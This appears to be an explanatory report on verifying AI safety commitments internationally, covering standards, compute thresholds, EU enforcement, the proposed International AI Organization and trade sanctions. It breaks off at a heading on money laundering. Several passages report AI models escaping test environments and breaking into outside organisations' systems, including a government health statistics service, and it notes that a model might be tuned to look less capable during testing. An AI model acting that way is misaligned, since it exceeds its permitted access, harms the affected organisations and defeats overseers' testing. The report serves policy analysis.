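# International verification of AI safety commitments and enforcement through trade sanctions

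## Commitments, verification and sanctions as they stand in 2026

International verification of AI safety commitments means checking, across borders, whether the companies that build advanced AI systems and the governments that oversee them keep their safety commitments. Trade sanctions are one proposed penalty for failing that check, under which countries would refuse to trade with the country or company responsible. States already use both tools in other fields. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites, and importing countries turn away some fish, timber and clothing because of how they were caught, cut or sewn. For AI, nearly all of these arrangements have yet to be put into practice.

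The proposals mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. A small number of companies build them, most of them in the United States and China, and customers anywhere can use them over the internet. A government that regulates only its own developers therefore leaves its people exposed to models built in other countries. It may also fear that its developers will fall behind rivals who face no such rules. Both concerns would ease if governments could agree on rules and verify that others were following them.

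### One promise, from wording to penalty

A commitment is a promise by a state or a developer, binding or voluntary, to do something or refrain from it for safety. For example, a developer might promise to test every frontier model before release for whether it can help with biological weapons, and to withhold any model that fails. This promise is easy for a developer to make because it needs only a decision by management. A government that made the same promise on behalf of the companies in its territory would need a law to hold them to it.

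Outsiders can't yet judge whether the developer keeps this promise, because its key terms are undefined. "Release" may or may not include use by the company's own staff or by a few chosen customers. "Help" could mean answering exam questions about viruses correctly, or it could mean getting novices further in a laboratory than a search engine would, and the same model might pass one test and fail the other. A standard is a written requirement precise enough for someone else to judge whether a party has met it. A standard for this promise might cover every model trained with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations (a compute threshold), require a trial that compares novices with and without the model, and set the difference in performance at which the model fails.

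Monitoring is the routine collection of information about what a party is doing. An AI developer, for example, might report each training run, test result and release date to an oversight office. Such reports are useful, but they would not include a model the developer never declared.

Verification is the process by which one party becomes confident that another is keeping a rule, usually by detecting breaches. An inspector would want evidence that the tests took place, that the tested model is the one customers now use, that nobody tuned it to appear less capable during testing, and that no undeclared model exists. Gathering this evidence requires access to the developer's computers, staff or records, which also hold the company's most valuable secrets.

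An inspector may miss a breach or raise a false alarm, which is a finding of breach against a party that complied. Because compliant models will usually outnumber the others, even a low rate of false alarms can produce many false accusations. In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 10 breach the standard, and the inspector catches 80% of breaches but also wrongly accuses 10% of the compliant models. The inspector then makes 8 correct accusations and 9 false ones, so a government that punished on accusations alone would be wrong more often than right.

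An international body could assess governments instead of inspecting models. Under this approach, called jurisdictional certification, the body certifies that a country's laws and regulators meet the standard. For the biological weapons test, it would ask whether the country has a law requiring the test, a regulator with staff who can run or check it, and a power to stop a release. A country could therefore hold a valid certificate while one of its developers cheats, and a scrupulous developer could be based in a country that has no certificate.

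The last step is the trade-linked sanction, a restriction on imports, exports or market access that governments impose because a country or firm does not comply. They might bar the developer's services from their markets, or stop selling chips to its country. Under conditional market access, goods or services are instead barred unless their origin is certified. Either way, the governments need a finding of breach that they trust and a domestic law that lets them act on it, and they must be willing to bear the cost of lost trade.

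### What the companies have promised

The closest thing to the example promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. The signatories include developers from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each company agreed to assess the severe risks of its models, to set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not bring the model's risks below the thresholds.

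The signatories had a duty to withhold models but no common standard, since each company chose its own thresholds and tests. In Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, but the Paris declaration contained no thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks in 2025. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty for companies that had published nothing.

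The newest set of promises is American. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), a partisan site's article that quotes the clauses at length, gives the four layers to which the companies agreed:

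- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and that keep models from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors and sees that the company fixes any problems.

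Biosecurity is on the list, so a signatory that never looked at biological risk would break its commitment. The example promise requires much more than that. None of the four layers sets a score at which a model fails or requires a company to withhold a model that does. The companies commit to remediating issues, but they decide what counts as an issue and when it has been resolved. The outside auditor is a real advance on Seoul, where outside evaluation was optional. But this auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so a firm that faithfully carried out a lax test for biological risk could pass.

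The accord is not a law, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and it establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing methodology. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, and the signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law later. If the companies write a shared test for biological risk, an auditor could hold them to it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which seems fair for now.

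All six companies are American, which limits the accord's usefulness to other countries. Foreign governments have no seat on the board committees and no right to see the auditors' reports.

### What the United Nations has set up

The United Nations has the widest membership of any forum on AI, and its work on AI so far consists of assessment and discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research on AI's risks and opportunities. Their reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and others discuss such findings and compare their approaches. It met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet again in New York in May 2027. Both mandates cover only non-military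 uses of AI.

The panel could be of some use for the example promise. A report on how much current models help a novice make a pathogen would give governments a common starting point for a standard, and agreement on evidence often comes before agreement on rules. However, the panel's members would have to rely on other people's research and whatever developers choose to share, because they have no right to demand a model for testing.

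The General Assembly has also scheduled an informal plenary for 15 December 2026. Member states hear briefings and exchange views at informal plenaries but adopt resolutions only in formal meetings, so this one cannot create an inspectorate. A later formal session could begin that process, but a treaty would still need the support of the governments that host the leading developers, and Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA.

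### The dialogue between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk to each other directly about AI. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The proposal left out American export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Five days later, after Trump had met President Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced a bilateral channel for serious incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the dialogue's next meeting due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

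Bessent described the dialogue more fully in a speech on 10 November, which Reuters covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also warned against overestimating how far the two countries' interests and approaches would converge.

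Nothing on that list involves inspection or a penalty. Bessent also did not commit to limiting the pace of development, according to *NO ILLUSIONS*, a report of the speech in The Yeshiva World, a smaller outlet. His later remarks are consistent with that report. On 20 November, after returning from another meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, he told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

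In the same interview, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The commitment has no clear standard. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions and operations, which is much narrower. There is no agreed text to settle which he meant, since VOA found the understanding in none of the written statements after the talks. Xi did say at the meeting that AI should always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, but that statement is broader than either of Bessent's.

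The incident channel is only slightly further along. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November public statements still did not specify who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident or what either government should do after an alert. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Bessent had said in September that he wanted the two sides to discuss protocols and agree on the leading dangers, giving uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers as examples, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. The Shenzhen summit produced pledges of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces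 Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Even a working channel would be useful in a crisis but would not let either country check the other, because it would carry only what a government decided to send. If a Chinese or American model failed a test of whether it would help users with biological weapons and its developer released it anyway, the other country would hear about it through the channel only if the first government knew and chose to tell.

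The US government restricts trade in AI hardware quite severely. AsiaOne reported that the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can purchase under licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called a second-tier chip. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the limits again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. These controls show that a government can use access to chips as leverage. But they are not trade-linked sanctions of the kind in the example, because no Chinese developer can regain access by passing a safety test. Their stated purpose is to protect an American lead, and China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures in response to the latest round.

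### Whether anyone may inspect or punish

As of December 2026, no international organisation with worldwide membership has the right to inspect an AI developer, demand access to a model, or penalise a company or country for breaking an AI safety rule. The nearest exception is the European Commission, which can evaluate general-purpose models under the EU AI Act and fine the companies that offer them in the European Union. The International AI Organization (IAIO), which Robert Trager and co-authors proposed in 2023 to set standards and certify countries, does not exist.

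Existing treaties do not fill the gap. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but its parties report to one another on how they carry it out, and their conference cannot inspect or fine companies. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions on a state that threatens international peace, but it has no AI safety standard to enforce, and any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution. Even the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned the weapons in the running example outright since 1975, has never had an inspectorate.

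OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. According to EconoTimes, the company reported no evidence that individual patient records had been accessed. Australia could question OpenAI, raise the matter with the US government or use its own laws, but it had no international inspector to check the company's account. It is also not a party to the incident channel between the United States and China.

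## Writing AI safety standards that can be checked

Before anyone can verify a safety commitment, someone has to turn it into a standard. The lack of one can disrupt access to AI models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a reported bypass of their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staffer, argued that nobody, including the administration, knew how a company could convince the government that such a model was safe to release.

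### Four ways to write the same rule

A rule for AI models can limit what goes into training, require the developer to take specific steps, set a required result on a named evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do), or limit how the model behaves once people use it. The table shows the promise about biological weapons written in each form, with invented numbers.

| Kind of rule | The promise rewritten | Evidence that would settle compliance |
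|---|---|---|
| Limit on inputs | No developer may release a model trained with more than 10^25 operations without a licence. | How many chips the developer used, how fast they are, and how long and how hard they ran |
| Duty of process | Before each release, the developer must assess whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and keep the record for five years. | Dated records, and interviews with the staff who made them |
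| Result on a named evaluation | Novices who use the model may not outperform novices who use a search engine by more than 10 percentage points on a set laboratory exercise. | The trial's data, or a repeat of the trial on the same model |
| Limit on behaviour in use | A released model must not give users practical instructions for making a pathogen. | Answers that an inspector can reproduce, usage logs and incident reports |

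An inspector can check compliance with the input limit by calculating training compute, which is the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that capacity the training run used, times its length in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of capacity for 30 days, perform about 10^25 operations. The developer can do the same calculation before training starts to find out whether it will need a licence. But training compute doesn't measure a model's biological capabilities, so a small model trained heavily on virology papers could stay below the limit, while a large model trained on none would exceed it.

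A duty of process is useful when nobody yet knows how to measure the danger, because the auditor only has to confirm that the developer carried out the assessment and kept the record. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, works largely this way. Companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can verify their claims, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). A developer can still complete every step badly, or complete them well, learn that its model is dangerous and release it anyway.

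A required test result measures the danger more directly, but the standard has to define the test in detail. Suppose 15 of 50 novices complete the exercise with the model and 10 of 50 with a search engine. The difference is 10 percentage points, exactly the limit, so the model passes. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 27 points, so the true effect could be zero or nearly three times the limit. Halving that interval would take about four times as many participants. So the standard has to specify the size of the trial and whether an unclear result counts for or against the developer.

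A standard also has to specify the right test. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, relays a point by the researcher Luca Righetti: a model that can't answer questions about biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that can may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. A cheap written test could clear some models, but it would also fail harmless ones.

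The EU has recently shown how to write a limit on AI behaviour. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a note by the law firm William Fry, explains that unless such output is the system's purpose, a provider breaks the rule only if the output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification and the system lacks adequate safeguards. An inspector could send the system a set of requests, count how often it produces prohibited images, and examine its filters.

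A biological weapons rule in this form would not punish a developer for a single fluke answer. It would also cover a model that became dangerous after an update, which a test before release would miss. However, much would depend on how "adequate" was defined. An inspector who relied on usage logs might also discover a breach only after someone had obtained instructions for a weapon. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually have no such logs.

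### How compute thresholds age

Counting operations takes much less work than running trials, so lawmakers tend to use a compute threshold as a filter and impose process duties or tests on the models above it. They then have to set the threshold at the right level, which changes over time.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, the paper that proposed the IAIO, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) sketched a licensing rule for models trained with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). They offered the number as an example and noted that regulators would have to adjust it. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the European Commission lists that threshold as under review.

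Outsiders can estimate a language model's training compute if they know its size and how much text it was trained on. The usual approximation is 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the numbers adjusted during training and tokens are fragments of text. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's published figure. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter and token counts, so the figures below for GPT-4 and Grok 3 are rough estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute.

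| Model | Year of release | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^24? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

When Trager and his co-authors published the IAIO sketch, GPT-4 was already about twenty times over the sketch's compute threshold. As training budgets grow, more ordinary models cross any fixed threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, a level that only frontier models once reached.

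Better training methods cause the opposite problem by letting capable models fall below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B and beat it on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, yet it falls below the EU's threshold. In 2024, Epoch researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over two years.

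A regulator therefore has to lower the threshold over time to keep covering the same dangerous capability, but raise it to cover only the frontier, so no single threshold can do both. In the EU, the Commission can partly remedy this by designating a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it then has to judge the model's capabilities, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

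Treaty proposals also differ on the compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found suggested thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, while President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10^26 for its reporting requirement. One proposal would have governments review the threshold at least once a year, and two other researchers suggested revising it as often as every couple of months. There is also disagreement about whether to count only the initial training run or also the compute used to improve and run the model afterwards. A standard has to specify which, or two honest inspectors could reach different totals for the same model.

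### Who writes standards and who checks against them

Much of the world's standard-setting takes place outside government. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish voluntary standards on subjects ranging from screw threads to medical devices. Their members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain. SC 42, a subcommittee the two organisations share, writes their AI standards. National bodies send experts to it, many of them company employees, who draft each standard and revise it in response to comments. A draft generally passes if two-thirds of the participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process often takes about three years.

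ISO and IEC write standards but leave it to certification bodies, usually private firms, to audit companies and issue certificates. An accreditation body audits the certification bodies to make sure they are competent. In forestry, for example, the Forest Stewardship Council writes the standard, more than forty certification bodies audit against it, and a single accreditation body oversees them, according to Trager and colleagues.

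The best-known standard from SC 42 is ISO/IEC 42001, which the two organisations published in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, so it applies to how an organisation runs its AI work. A company has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. It may leave out some of the listed controls if it gives reasons.

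For the biological weapons promise, a 42001 certificate would show that an outside auditor found a working system for identifying and managing risks. If the developer had listed biological misuse among its risks, the auditor might have sampled the records. The certificate would not show that any model had passed a test, because 42001 sets no passing score and does not require the auditor to run the model. The developer also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers.

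Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an accredited certification body, had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. According to Biometric Update, the company reported in 2026 that systems under evaluation had reached other organisations' computers after a configuration error gave them internet access. A company with sound procedures can still set up a test badly, so the incident does not prove that the auditors made a mistake. But a foreign government that wanted to know whether a given model was safe would learn little from the certificate.

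European standards can have more legal force. CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, run a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. The European Commission asked them to write standards to support the AI Act. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The standards mainly cover high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 partly because the standards are late. The postponement does not affect the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

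### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are the closest thing to a binding standard for individual models. Since August 2025, providers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

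A provider can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and was published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, a company writes a framework for managing severe risks and sends a report on each model with systemic risk to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code. Meta declined in 2025, so it had to demonstrate compliance with the Act in some other way.

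Signatories must assess the risk that a model will help with biological weapons, so the Code covers most of the example promise. A developer has to test the model, explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and hold the model back if it is not. However, as under the Seoul commitments, each developer sets its own level of acceptable risk, so two companies could get the same trial result and reach opposite decisions. The AI Office can challenge a weak justification, but it has no common threshold to judge it against.

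The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these providers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, access models to evaluate them, require corrective measures and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. Another law firm, CMS, describes proposed rules that would let the Commission require access to a provider's source code and model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

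So far the Commission has mostly requested information. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information.

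The incidents exposed a weakness in the Act, which does not make clear whether it covers models still being tested. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, which would exclude a model that does damage during testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. A court may have to decide whether that reading is correct.

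The other weakness is that the Commission depends on what companies report. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had filed incident reports but that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties rest on the providers' own declarations.

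That would take more people. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the advocacy group Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Private committees and treaty bodies

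If a global standard goes further than the Code and sets a common pass mark, someone has to choose that mark. A private body could recruit experts and start work without waiting for governments to ratify anything. But Trager and colleagues point out that a few companies have most of the necessary expertise, and they call industry capture of standards bodies an "ever-present concern". The developers' experts would help decide how dangerous a model may be before its developer has to withhold it. They could favour a pass mark that their employers' models already meet, or a test so expensive that smaller rivals can't afford it.

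Companies can capture the auditors as well. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares proposals for competing private AI auditors with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their loan packages, and a bank that expected a poor rating could take its business to a more compliant agency. Government certification of the agencies did not prevent this. The comparison is good when a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, but weaker if a regulator assigns the auditor.

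Defenders of private bodies reply that treaty bodies are too slow. Governments have to agree on a mandate, negotiate a text and ratify it, and by then the technology may have changed. Singapore proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards in September 2026. Two months later, according to Biometric Update, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration calling for a General Assembly resolution just to start negotiations. A training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the first draft could easily be obsolete by the time the convention took effect.

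The European record does not fit this contrast well. JTC 21 belongs to private associations and missed its deadlines, while the Commission's experts produced the Code in under a year. A body's ability to change the technical details without reopening the whole agreement seems to matter more. Shipping treaties already allow this. Under the main convention on safety at sea, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. An AI treaty could name the risks and leave the thresholds and tests to an expert committee under a similar procedure.

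Companies could still capture such a committee, but its voting rules could make that harder. The Forest Stewardship Council divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, so companies cannot pass a standard alone. Governments, particularly those of the United States and China, might not accept that arrangement for AI. If they insisted on weighting votes by computing power, the equivalent of shipping's tonnage rule, the two countries could probably block any amendment their developers disliked.

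## Certifying countries and restricting trade with the rest

A government may accept a safety standard in principle and still have little reason to impose it on its own developers, especially if rivals abroad ignore it. To give governments a reason, Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries, and whose members would refuse to trade in AI with countries that fail. The plan covers civilian AI, meaning everything except systems that states build for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. Trager and colleagues left those systems out because arms control is slow and often fails, and because private companies were probably already doing most frontier research.

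### How the IAIO would work

Regulators in the leading AI countries would first share what they had learned and help other governments set up similar agencies. A group of willing states would then found the IAIO and write minimum standards with national regulators and companies. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a very partial agreement among a few major players would be enough to begin.

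The IAIO would assess each country on two points: whether its laws contain the standards, and whether its regulator can reliably enforce them. National regulators would license the companies and models. Trager and colleagues sketch three licences that a country might have to require before it could be certified:

- A licence for each frontier model above a compute threshold. The developer describes the training method, data and hardware before training begins, and the developer or an outside assessor examines the risks. The regulator can check that the training ran on the declared hardware, and it sets conditions for release, such as protection against copying and harmful modification.
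- A licence for each company that trains models on this scale. The company has to show that its systems are secure, that it follows guidance on sharing models and that it has obeyed the rules in the past.
- A licence for each large data centre, for example one with more than 1,000 specialised chips. The operator accounts for every chip it buys, reports customers who train frontier models, and refuses service to unlicensed companies and projects.

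The data centre licence makes the other two harder to evade. A developer that skipped the test for whether its model helps people make biological weapons could not get a model licence, and without one, no licensed data centre in the country could rent it computing power. The paper's example numbers are also fairly consistent, since a data centre with 1,000 modern chips would need about a month to reach the example threshold of 10^24 operations. A developer could still spread one training run over several smaller sites, so the paper suggests that regulators also consider how close together the chips are and how well they are connected.

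Many countries could not afford a regulator capable of all this. The IAIO would therefore offer to monitor companies on a government's behalf, while the government would remain responsible for punishing them. This would save money and might also earn more trust. Hans Blix made a similar point about nuclear inspections when he led the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), saying that people have less confidence in a lift if only the building's owner has inspected it.

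Members would then write the certificates into their trade laws. They would allow the sale of relevant imported AI products only if every country in the supply chain had a certificate. The broadest version of this rule would also cover goods that contain no AI, if an AI system from an uncertified country helped to develop them. Members would also stop exporting specialised chips, models and AI products to uncertified countries. Existing groups that control exports of missile technology and chemical weapons ingredients offer a useful precedent. When one member refuses a sale, the others agree not to undercut it by selling to the same buyer.

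A certificate would not guarantee access to chips, however, because the authors expect governments to apply other conditions too. If the United States kept its current limits on chip sales to China after China had passed an IAIO assessment, China would gain much less from passing.

### Making members enforce the bans

In the weaker version of the plan, the IAIO asks its members to adopt the trade restrictions, and each member decides whether to do so. In the stronger version, a country must put the restrictions into its own law to be certified.

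The stronger version is meant to solve a free-rider problem. Suppose an IAIO with ten members withdraws the certificate of an eleventh country, and each member buys $1 billion of AI services a year from that country. A member that bans those services bears the whole cost of its ban, while everyone benefits from a safer AI industry. Each member would therefore prefer to leave the bans to the other nine, and if enough of them do, nobody enforces the rule.

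Now suppose a member loses its own certificate if it keeps trading with the offender, and that it does $9 billion of AI trade with the other nine members. Enforcing the ban costs it $1 billion, but refusing costs it $9 billion. Members who want to spare the offender would have to agree to change the international rules. Trager and colleagues say this reverses the usual logic "to some extent", because enforcement happens by default and avoiding it takes collective action by governments. They add that a similar requirement has worked well in some areas of shipping regulation.

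By the same arithmetic, the organisation can collapse if a large market leaves. Suppose each member does $12 billion of trade with the departing country and $9 billion with the other members. A member loses $12 billion of trade if it obeys the clause and $9 billion if it gives up the certificate, so a member that cares only about trade will leave too. The remaining members then have less trade with one another to protect and more to gain by leaving. The paper acknowledges that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade that reduces the stronger agreement to the weaker one, or ends it altogether.

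The clause may also move the free-rider problem to an earlier stage. A finding of breach would oblige every member to cut off trade, so officials who wanted to avoid that could decline to make the finding. They would be most tempted to do so when the offender was a large market. The automatic penalty is therefore useful only if the body that triggers it is able to report breaches honestly.

### Civil aviation

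The IAIO borrows from three existing systems, of which civil aviation is probably the closest. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well governments oversee the safety of their airlines, airports and air traffic services. Audit teams work through a standard set of questions, and the edition that applied from 2022 to 2024 had 790. The questions cover eight "critical elements" of oversight, including aviation law, staff qualifications, surveillance and the resolution of safety issues.

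According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, a country's score is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers. Auditors record a deficiency if they can't obtain enough evidence that a country complies, and they remove it only after checking the correction. They can check new laws and procedures from ICAO's headquarters, but some questions require a visit.

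If an AI audit counted missing evidence against a country, the country might fail because its government was protecting a developer's secrets, even though its developers complied fully. But if the auditors excused missing evidence, a government could hide a breach by claiming that the evidence was secret.

Most countries have accepted these audits. By January 2025, ICAO had carried out audit activities in 187 member states, which oversee 99% of international air traffic. The average score for 159 countries rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. But countries did better at passing laws than at acting on them. In 2024 they averaged 78.3% for basic aviation legislation, 63.1% for surveillance of the industry and 57.1% for resolving safety issues. Over the decade, scores rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points on the five audited elements that cover laws, institutions, staff and guidance,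 but by about 3.7 points on the three that cover licensing, surveillance and resolving safety issues.

Countries' audit scores can also fall. When ICAO compared countries' latest audits with their previous ones, scores had risen in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fallen in 39, by an average of 15. An AI certificate could therefore go out of date quite quickly, especially since the rules for AI would change faster than those for aircraft.

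ICAO leaves it to governments to turn away aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards. If a regulator fails, the FAA can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States without assessing them individually. China and the European Union have related policies. A country whose airlines want to reach the largest markets therefore has to meet at least some of ICAO's standards and convince other governments, as well as ICAO, that it does.

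The system can help a weak regulator as well as exclude its airlines. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train the regulator's staff, and other countries donated courses. Trager and colleagues want the IAIO to provide similar help, which would be useful to governments that are willing to regulate AI but lack the expertise.

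It's hard to know how much the audits have improved safety. Trager and colleagues point out that there were 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. But the audit programme began only in 1999, when aircraft were already much safer, and ICAO lists better technology and other oversight measures among the causes of the decline in fatal accidents since then.

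### Shipping

Shipping regulation also includes checks on individual vessels. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), another UN agency, audits whether member states apply its standards to ships flying their flags and to their own ports and coasts. It can't penalise a country that does badly, but other governments can use its findings when they decide how to treat ships from that country.

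Those governments can refuse a ship entry to their ports or detain it there. A ship that has called at a port in a non-compliant country may also face expensive inspections and delays at its next stop. Shipowners therefore have a reason to avoid countries with poor records, and those countries may lose business.

Port inspection limits the damage a careless national regulator can do. A shipowner can register a vessel in a country with weak oversight, but the vessel still has to enter other countries' ports, where inspectors can look for faulty lifeboats or missing safety equipment. AI has no very good equivalent. A foreign government can test a chatbot's answers over the internet, but it can't tell from them whether the developer secured its data centre or concealed another model. Importing countries would therefore have to rely on certificates more than port inspectors do.

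### Money laundering

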